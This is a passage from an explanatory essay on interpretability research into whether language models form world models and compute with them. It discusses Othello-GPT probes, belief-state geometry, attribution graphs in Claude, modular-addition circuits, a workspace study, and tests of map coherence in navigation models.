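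Chess gives similar results. In 2024, Adam Karvonen trained a model on records of real chess games, recovered the board from its activations with linear probes, and changed the model's moves by editing its internal representation of the board. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained a transformer on small programs that steer a robot around a grid, each preceded by examples of the grid before and after the program runs. The text never showed the grid between those points, but a probe could recover the intermediate grids from the activations, and did so more accurately as training went on. Jin and Rinard also changed what the commands meant, for instance by swapping left and right, and fitted new probes to the resulting grids. The new meanings were harder for the probes to learn, which suggests that the language model had learned the original ones. If the probes had been working out the grids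 themselves, both sets of meanings should have been about equally easy to learn.

All of this counts against the view that training on tokens can only produce statistics about tokens. The opinion paper *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) uses such results to argue, against LeCun, that tokens are only a language model's interface and that its model of the world is in the activations. This describes Othello-GPT well, but LeCun's main concern was planning, and tracking a board isn't planning.

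But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the moves completely determine the board and every game in the data obeys the rules. English text leaves out most of the situation it describes, and some of it is false. The model also never learned what a physical board or disc is. It learned how 60 symbols constrain each other, and Li and colleagues supplied the link to the squares by fitting the probe to actual board positions. Bender and Koller could therefore accept the result and still say that the model could not pick out an Othello board from a row of objects.

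### Maps and timelines

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for something similar in models trained on ordinary text. They ran the names of about 40,000 places and 37,500 historical figures, along with song, film and book titles and newspaper headlines, through Meta's Llama 2 models. Linear probes on the largest model, with 70 billion weights, predicted the coordinates of places around the world with an R² of 0.91, the year in which a historical figure died with 0.84, and release dates with 0.89. The R² was only 0.36 for places within New York City, probably because most of them are obscure.

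Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could score highly on world coordinates even if the model represented only which country each place is in, because the probe could learn where the countries are and put every French town in the middle of France. To test this, they fitted probes without any places from one country and then tested them on that country. Their error measure for each place was the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guesses would average 50%. The average error rose from 7% to 16% when the country was left out. The probes put a left-out country in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark treat this as weak evidence that the model represents where places are relative to each other, while the probe memorises how to convert that into latitude and longitude.

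They also intervened on the smallest model. One of its neurons (a single unit in a layer) tended to be more active for later release dates. They gave the model prompts that named a song, film or book and ended with "was written in 19", then fixed that neuron at different values. This changed the decade the model predicted for all three works, so the model uses at least some of its information about time.

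Word associations might explain much of the probes' success. Places in the same region appear in text about the same languages, foods and weather, and people from the same century appear with the same wars and professions. Barenholtz (2026) tested this in *World Properties without World Models* using static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that often occur near it. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name and fitted the same kind of probe to the averages. The probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death.

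Llama 2 did considerably better, but mostly by getting the right country or century. Within a country or century, all the methods Barenholtz tested were poor at putting items in order. Much of the remaining gap came from names that several people or places share. Static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which keep such cases apart, matched the smallest Llama 2 model on years of death, but on coordinates they matched only Pythia 2.8B, a weaker model. His comparison doesn't cover interventions, so the result for the time neuron still stands.

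Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how word associations can produce a map. They start from the observation that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. If P(i) is the frequency of month i and d the distance between months i and j, they assume that

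P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(d)

where C is a function of the distance only. Word vectors capture the strongest patterns in such co-occurrences, and Karkada and colleagues prove that under this assumption those patterns are sine and cosine waves. For month number m, the two strongest are cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), which place the twelve months around a circle like the hours on a clock. Years don't repeat, so they lie along an open curve, and a linear probe can read off the date by combining several waves. The same argument in two dimensions applies to places. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes for months and years both in simple word vectors and in large language models.

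The months still formed a circle even after researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months. The use of many other words varies with the season, so "January" and "February" both occur near words for snow, and "July" doesn't. The months end up in the right order because the time of year affects a large part of the vocabulary.

This shows that word associations may be enough to produce a map that a probe can read, which is much less than Gurnee and Tegmark's "basic ingredients of a world model" might suggest. I don't think it shows that the maps are fake. The associations have this shape because the year is a cycle and distance matters in the world, so a model that learns them learns something true about both. The shapes may also be more complicated than Gurnee and Tegmark's straight directions for latitude, longitude and time. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*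 (2026) fits curves and surfaces to the same kind of data from Llama 2, and preliminary results in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) suggest that longitude isn't linear, which would make sense because it wraps around the globe.

A harder test is whether a model can map a scene it has just read about, because it can't have stored that map during training. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, probed for the positions of objects in made-up scenes, intervened on the representations of those positions, and concluded that models represent such layouts. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports more mixed results. Its probes for spatial relations reached an R² of only 0.37 to 0.40. Replacing activations in the middle layers still shifted the answers in the expected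 direction, so the models used the spatial information, but the representations were fragile and differed from task to task.

*SpatialText* (2026), which examined only models' answers, found that they did well at recalling stated facts about a room and at reasoning from a fixed, overhead view, but failed badly when they had to take the viewpoint of someone in the room. The paper takes this as a sign that language models don't build spatial models at all. The interventions suggest instead that they build partial ones and often can't rotate them to match another viewpoint.

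### Why prediction can require a record of the world

These experiments show that some models keep track of things their text doesn't state, and there is also a theoretical reason to expect this. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) describe a source that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, as in 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1. A reader who starts at an unknown point has to work out which of the three steps comes next.

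Before the first token, each step has a probability of 1/3. The step that always emits 0 therefore produces a 0 with probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, and the random step produces one with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If the first token is 0, it is twice as likely to have come from the step that always emits 0, so there is a 2/3 chance that the source will emit its fixed 1 next and a 1/3 chance that it will start the cycle again with 0. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

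| Tokens so far | Fixed 0 comes next | Fixed 1 comes next | Random bit comes next | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A perfect predictor has to distinguish two histories whenever they make different futures likely, even if the probabilities for the next token are the same. For example, after both 01 and 10, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the token after that must be 0 in the first case (after 010) and 1 in the second (after 100). A model that had merged 01 and 10 would have to give each possibility a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit on a token that it could have predicted with certainty.

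The three middle columns show the probability of each hidden state of the source, given the tokens so far. Shai and colleagues call these probabilities a belief state, where "belief" is a technical term that implies nothing about a mind. In Othello, the board and whose turn it is determine which moves are legal, so tracking the board helps a model predict legal moves.

This argument applies strictly only to a network that reads one token at a time and keeps nothing but a summary of the past. A transformer's attention can go back to earlier tokens, so the model could in principle work out the difference between 01 and 10 later, when the difference affects its prediction. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a transformer keeps track of belief states as it reads.

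Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two other sources. One, called Mess3, has three hidden states and emits three tokens. A belief state for Mess3 consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. The points for all possible histories form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. When Shai and colleagues fitted a linear probe from the model's 64 activations to the correct belief states, the probe's predictions reproduced the fractal. The fractal became clearer during training and also appeared for histories that they had not used to fit the probe. They then shuffled the belief states among the histories and refitted the probe. Its predictions all collapsed to the middle of the triangle, which shows that the probe alone did not produce the fractal.

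The other source emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The transformer still represented these states differently. The distances between its representations matched the distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, but those between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The entire pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations from all the layers.

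They did not intervene on the belief states, so their results don't show how the model uses them. A transformer built by hand also predicts the second source optimally without representing its belief states linearly, so optimal prediction doesn't require a linear representation. Their sources had at most five hidden states. Ordinary text has so many possible belief states that a model could keep only a compressed version of them, and nobody knows what it would leave out.

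*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) tests the same idea in a setting with an obvious map. It trains transformers on the moves (left, right, up or down) of a walker that must reach a certain point on a grid after exactly 20 steps. The walker's position and the number of steps taken are enough to predict everything that can follow, so the model doesn't need to represent the order of the moves.

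The first layer did almost exactly that. It turned each move into a direction, with left opposite right and up opposite down, and averaged the directions. It also represented how many steps the walker had taken. After right, right, up, for example, the average move is two thirds of a step right and one third up, and three steps at that average lead to the point two right and one up. In one version, obstacles gave the next move the same probabilities at three different positions, although the walker's later path depended on which position it was in. The transformers still represented the three positions differently.

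Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time, predicted the moves equally well. Probes could also read the position from their activations, but it was mixed with other information rather than laid out as a separate map. So good prediction required both kinds of network to track the walker, but it didn't determine how they represented its position. Failing to find a separate map in another model would not prove that the model wasn't keeping track.

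The hidden source that produces ordinary text includes the writer as well as the world. To predict a conspiracy theorist's next sentence about the moon landing, a model has to track what the writer believes happened, but it may not need to track what did happen. That fits Sutton's view of language models, but a good enough predictor can still benefit from tracking whatever else people's words depend on, such as a game board or a city's location.

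### Does keeping track amount to understanding?

Some people draw a much stronger conclusion from these experiments. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that he found Othello-GPT compelling evidence that language models build world models, and that he was comfortable saying they understand the world to some extent. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) define a world model as an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They accept that world models are an advance on surface patterns, but argue that having one falls short of human understanding. They don't claim that AI systems can't understand.

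Their clearest example, from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer made of dominoes. Each domino springs back up after it falls, so chains of them can carry signals and test whether a number is prime. Someone sets up 641 dominoes as the input and notices that one domino further along never falls. A person with a perfect record of the dominoes could explain this by pointing out that none of its neighbours fell either, and could explain the neighbours the same way. The better explanation is that 641 is prime and this domino falls only when the machine finds a divisor.

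Gupta and Pruthi's second example is mathematical proof. A reader can check that every step of a proof follows from the previous ones without seeing why the steps come in that order or which one contains the main idea. They mention a famous one-sentence proof about which primes are sums of two squares. Many mathematicians can easily check this proof but struggle to understand it.

Defenders of world models could reply that these models can include more abstract states, such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if anything can count as a state, no failure could count against world models, and the understanding would simply have been put into the states. I think this is a good objection to world models as a general theory of understanding, but a weaker one to a claim about a particular network, because researchers could test that claim. They could look for a feature that separates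 primes from other numbers, test it on new numbers, and change it to see whether the model then predicts that the domino will fall. If the prediction stayed the same, that would count against the claim.

Their last example is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons can move only in certain orbits. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they argue that nobody understands this theory without knowing which problem it solved, namely why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies. This example seems less suited to language models. Textbooks explain Bohr's reasons repeatedly, so a language model can probably state them more easily than it can simulate an electron. A test for world models wouldn't show whether the model grasped those reasons or only stated them.

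The domino and proof examples are about what Beckmann and Queloz call principled understanding, in which one rule accounts for many facts. Othello-GPT's record of the board is better evidence for their second grade, state-of-the-world understanding, because the model updates it as discs change colour and uses it to predict moves. The probes and edits show that this record exists and affects the predictions, but not whether the model works out the board by applying the rules of Othello or by combining many shortcuts that usually give the same result.

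## Do models compute with what they represent?

When researchers edited Othello-GPT's record of the board, its predictions changed to match, so the model uses that record. But the edits don't show how it gets from a list of moves to a board, or from the board to a legal move. To find out, researchers trace a computation from input to output, then check the trace by interfering with the computation. They have done this almost completely for very small networks and partly for models people use every day. Some of the computations they found look like algorithms or chains of reasoning, while others look more like collections of shortcuts.

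### From features to graphs

A probe detects only what the researcher chose to look for, but tracing a computation requires knowing what the model represents along the way, including things nobody thought of. Looking at single neurons doesn't help much, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Each concept has a direction spread over many neurons, and these directions overlap, which causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

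A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating the concepts again. It is a small network that takes in a language model's activations x and learns to reproduce them, but it has to pass them through a very wide middle layer in which only a few units should be active at a time. If x̂ is the copy and f₁ to fₙ are the values of the middle units, which can't be negative, training reduces

(squared distance between x and x̂) + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

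where λ sets the price of keeping units active. The cheapest way to make a good copy is to reserve a unit for each pattern that keeps recurring, and many of these patterns match something a person can name. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet came from a sparse autoencoder.

Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, so the name is a guess until an intervention supports it. Beckmann and Queloz describe one such intervention, in which Anthropic's researchers fixed the bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum. When a user then asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

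A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active at one point in the network, but not how they produce each other. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to trace how features affect each other in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced the model's non-attention layers with a substitute built from 30 million features. The substitute resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to produce the layers' output instead of copying their input. For each prompt they studied, they calculated how much each active feature raised or lowered later features and the scores of possible next tokens. In the graph, the nodes are features and the arrows are these effects. They removed nodes with little influence and grouped features with similar meanings by hand.

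The substitute doesn't match the original exactly, so each graph contains error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The attention patterns come from the original model, so a graph can show that attention carried information about Texas to the end of a sentence, but not why it carried that information. For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis, which they test by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

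### Addition on a clock

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer does modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 (modulo 12). The network added numbers from 0 to 112, modulo 113, and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number was a token, with nothing to indicate that 7 comes after 6.

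The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, as is typical of grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the network was by then using trigonometry instead of relying on memorised sums.

It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. Two standard identities then give the cosine and sine of the sum:

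cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

To score a possible answer c, the network in effect turns the clock back by c hours:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score.

The same method works for 9 + 5 on an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. Nine becomes 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1. Five becomes 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The cosine of the sum is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and its sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The angle with that cosine and sine is 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The method doesn't require dividing by 12 and taking the remainder, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

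With 113 hours, one such clock isn't precise enough. For 55 + 71, the right answer is 13 and scores 1, but 12 and 14 both score 0.998. The network therefore uses five clocks at once, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On four of these, a change of one hour moves the hand by more than a quarter of a turn. If all five clocks count equally, 13 gets a total score of 5, and 12 and 14 get about −2.

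Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the computation. The loss rose considerably when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output scores, but fell by 70% when they removed everything else. They also identified ten directions in the activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When they removed those directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

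They used similar removals to see when the network had learned the algorithm, and found that it had done so well before its accuracy on new sums jumped. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorised the training sums and made no use of the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually came to rely on them, but its loss on new sums barely changed, probably because what remained of the memorised answers still interfered. Accuracy on new sums jumped only when weight decay, a penalty on large weights used during training, removed those remains.

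This is the clearest known case of a network replacing a list of facts with a rule, and Beckmann and Queloz count it as principled understanding. But the network had only one task, and it didn't grok without weight decay or some similar pressure towards simplicity. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. The trigonometric solution isn't limited to transformers trained on tokens, since *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in an image generator that did the same kind of addition with pictures.

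### Intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A commercial language model must learn far more than one kind of sum, so it might rely on memorised phrases where a small network needs a rule. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly continued with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have repeated the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

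The attribution graph contained both steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model completed the prompt with something other than a capital.

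They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded which features represented California. Back in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". But the graph showed shortcuts alongside the two-step route, so the model didn't rely on reasoning alone. Swapping in a place that wasn't a US state also worked, but the researchers sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly.

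In the study's best-known example, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line, about a man and a carrot, ended in "grab it". It wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, even though a model that writes one token at a time could wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit".

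Lindsey and colleagues also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. So training to predict the next token can produce a mechanism that prepares for a token several words ahead. This is possible because the loss on the last word of a line can also change how the model processes everything before it. But Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their tools missed the features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan.

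Another experiment tested whether the model reuses the same machinery across languages. Researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages, while separate features tracked the language. When the researchers replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt, though the new features had to be six times as active as normal. The shared features still affected English words more directly than French or Chinese ones.

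For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits and a memorised table entry saying that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Nothing in the graph matched this. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums from the explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through whatever weight changes reduced the loss. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence about that method, even when it describes a correct way to get the answer.

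The feature that served as the table entry for 6 and 9 was also active on text that wasn't written as a sum. One example was a table of astronomical observations, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. If volume 1 came out in 1960, volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. Nobody had labelled the citation as an addition problem, so the model must have picked up that it called for addition, though how it does that is unknown.

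Lindsey and colleagues selected these examples from their successes. They report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model. They call their examples existence proofs and accept that the selection is biased towards what their tools can detect. Some of their checks are weak evidence because the way they intervene guarantees that certain effects between features will agree with the graph, so they put the most weight on changes in what the model writes. The Sacramento answer and the new rhymes pass this stricter test, but we can't infer from them how often the model reasons in steps.

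### Many shortcuts at once

The two paths for 36 + 59 might be part of a larger, less tidy mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz draw on research, including work by Yaniv Nikankin and co-authors, that describes ordinary addition in language models as the combined effect of many independent heuristics. Some respond to whether the sum is odd or even, others to its last digit, and others to whether it falls within a particular narrow or wide range. Each heuristic is compatible with many answers, but together they can narrow the options to one. For 36 + 59, only 95 is odd, ends in 5 and lies between 90 and 100.

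Such a model may still really be adding. Its rule for last digits is exact for numbers of any length, and people also memorise the sums of single digits. The school method differs because the carried 1 links each column to the next, so the same procedure works however many digits the numbers have. In the model's collection of heuristics, nothing connects the last digit with the estimate of the size. If the estimate for 36 + 59 came out at 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be ten too low.

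Othello-GPT works in a similar way. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Lin and co-authors found in 2024 that the model uses many local rules. For example, one rule updates particular squares only when a player moves to A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other components detect board patterns that make a move legal. "Clock neurons" track how far the game has progressed and favour moves common at that stage, such as moves to the edge late in the game.

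A person who has learned Othello applies the same rule everywhere, that discs trapped in a line change colour. Othello-GPT seems to have learned many special cases of this rule, which together are accurate enough that its top prediction is almost never illegal. The evidence that it represents the board still stands, but this means a model can represent the state of a world almost perfectly without having a compact version of the rules for how it changes.

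Recalling a fact can also involve several mechanisms at once. When Claude 3.5 names the sport Michael Jordan plays, words like "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of sports in general, including football. His name also raises basketball's score and lowers those of other sports. The right answer comes from adding the two effects.

Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms and compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. They cite an experiment by Merullo and co-authors that separated weights that matter a little for many inputs from weights that matter only for a few inputs. Removing the second kind made the model much worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but largely spared its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions about a text it was given. So the same network contains both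 general and narrow mechanisms, and researchers can partly remove one kind without the other.

Researchers have found a circuit that correctly handles the logical form of syllogisms, but other mechanisms that respond to what the sentences are about can outweigh it. As a result, a model is less likely to accept a valid argument if it concludes that some apples are institutions than if it concludes that apples are fruits.

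People make the same mistake, and Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that human thinking also relies on shortcuts. But they think people, unlike language models, can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a few principles that explain many cases. They regard this preference for simple explanations as a mark of mature understanding and find nothing like it in language models. Even broad success on a task therefore can't show whether a model used a principle or many shortcuts. They conclude that we shouldn't trust the model as we would a person who had explained the same facts by a few principles.

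That conclusion about trust seems right, but the contrast with people depends on how a network is trained. The small network in the modular addition experiment lost its memorised answers because weight decay penalised them and a single rule covered the whole task. Training puts less of this pressure on a model with billions of weights and all of the web to predict. A shortcut that improves predictions on a few thousand sentences may survive even if the model also has the general rule. The clutter of shortcuts may therefore reflect what training rewards, and a different objective could produce less of it.

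### A shared workspace

If the committee's members worked alone, a model should have difficulty using one piece of information in several ways. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents evidence that the members share more information than this picture suggests. The researchers, at Anthropic, worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated some experiments on other Claude models. The paper borrows its central idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, most of the brain's processing is specialised and unconscious, but a small part of the information enters a shared workspace, where many processes can use it and the person can report it.

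To look for something similar in a model, Gurnee and colleagues used a tool they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. For a given layer ℓ, they calculated

J = average of ∂(final activations at position t′) / ∂(activations of layer ℓ at position t)

over a thousand prompts and over all positions t′ from t onwards. Multiplying a layer's activations by J and scoring the result as if it came from the last layer gives a ranked list of tokens. These are the words that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point. Because of the averaging, a word can appear on the list even if the model never writes it in this particular text.

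For each word, the lens also gives a direction that researchers can use to change the activations. In one test, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then exchanged the amount of "spider" in the activations for the amount of "ant" and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

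They tested 50 questions that required an unstated step like this. The swap produced the answer that fitted the new step in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step worked about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then its number of legs. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "spider" already contains a little of "8", so that the swap changed the answer directly. The experiment also supports the earlier finding about rhymes. In a couplet by Sonnet 4.5, "fight" appeared in the lens at the start of the second line, and swapping it for "light" at every position changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light".

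For the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42 and then 49 as the computation moved through the layers of Opus 4.5, so the results appeared in the order the problem requires. This doesn't contradict the work on addition, because the model could still use heuristics to get each number.

To test whether different processes use the same representation, the researchers replaced the model's representation of France with that of another country in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. When they substituted China, all of the answers changed to match. Across 16 such tasks involving countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model may process small numbers outside the workspace, or its representation of them may not line up with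 the directions the lens assigns to number words.

Most of what the model represents lies outside this workspace. In the layers where the workspace operates, only about 25 of the lens's directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. To test how much this small part matters, Gurnee and colleagues found the direction for an unstated step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the workspace and a much larger part outside it. On 90 questions, swapping the part inside changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the part outside worked 28% of the time, and only 6% when they kept the workspace from changing.

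Other tasks hardly used the workspace. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it carried on in fluent Spanish.

Removing the ten most active directions at each position also impaired some tasks more than others. The strongest version of this removal reduced accuracy on the questions with an unstated step almost to zero. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text, pick out an answer from a passage and do well on multiple-choice tests of knowledge. It also did better on arithmetic word problems when it wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

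These experiments complicate the committee picture but don't contradict it. Many mechanisms can read from the same small set of representations, which helps explain how a model can combine facts it has never seen together. But sharing representations doesn't amount to preferring simple principles, and much of the computation still happens outside them. The experiments also suggest one way that Claude 3.5 Haiku could add correctly but describe its method wrongly. The steps that produce an answer may never pass through anything the model can put into words.

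Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the result follows partly from the method. The lens selects directions by their effect on what the model writes, so they are expected to affect what it reports. The evidence from unstated steps and from tasks that don't need the workspace is more informative, because the lens's definition didn't guarantee it. The basic lens also covers only concepts that match a single token, so it misses or splits up many others. Gurnee and colleagues add that a transformer lacks some features that the theory describes in the brain, including the loops that send information from the workspace back to the specialised processes.

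Anthropic invited comments from outside experts and published them in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of the experts, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and the neurologist Lionel Naccache, helped to develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired much of the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say they exchanged questions with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey in May and June, and that Anthropic's paper was still changing partly in response. They therefore influenced the work they were commenting on, which also tests an idea of theirs in a new kind of system.

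Gurnee and colleagues use the word "conscious" in their title, but they discuss only whether information is available for reasoning and report, and take no position on whether the model has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings don't demonstrate whether Claude has subjective experiences.

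## Does accurate prediction show that the underlying rule was learned?

Vafa, Chen and colleagues found in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that a model can give correct directions through a city without having a correct map of it. They trained transformers on taxi journeys in Manhattan, each written as tokens for the starting point and the destination, followed by the compass direction of every step. The models never saw a map, but the researchers could check every direction against one with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street.

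The researchers took starting points and destinations from taxi records and worked out the routes in three ways. One model learned from the shortest routes. Another learned from the routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly changed the length of each street to imitate traffic. A third learned from random routes.

When asked for routes between new pairs of places, the models gave drivable routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the first model found the shortest route 97% of the time. Almost every turn was legal. A linear probe could also recover the taxi's current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time. By the measures researchers had used for Othello, these models had learned the streets.

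### Two tests for a map

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that is right about every possible next move in every situation has recovered the whole map. But a model that is almost always right may have recovered none of it. In their example, two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A model that picks a column at random, without any information about the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

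Looking further ahead exposes such a model. In a world with a fixed list of states and fixed rules for moving between them, any two states allow different sequences of moves, though the difference may take many moves to appear. Vafa and colleagues based two tests on this.

The compression test uses two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same turns are possible after both, so the model should accept the same continuations. The distinction test uses two routes that reach different intersections or have different destinations. Some sequence of turns is then possible after one route but not the other, and the model should accept that sequence only after the route where it is possible. The researchers counted a turn as accepted if the model gave it a probability above 1%.

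| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (share of true differences found) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | almost 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | almost 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A model with the true map would score 1 on both tests. The model trained on random routes told different situations apart almost perfectly, but in half the cases it treated two routes to the same place differently.

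Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by that model's directions. Their method added streets to the real map only when a route made no sense without them. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors on an otherwise correct map could not have caused this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

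They then forced the models to take detours by replacing some of their turns with other legal turns. The share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69% when they replaced 1% of its turns, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. But the random-route model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when they replaced half its turns, even though its implied map was badly wrong. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* overstates the result when it reports that detours caused all the navigation models to fail.

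Similarly, an Othello model trained on random games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly and failed immediately when the researchers forced unusual moves. Vafa suggests that random players show a model all the possible moves, including bad ones that champions avoid.

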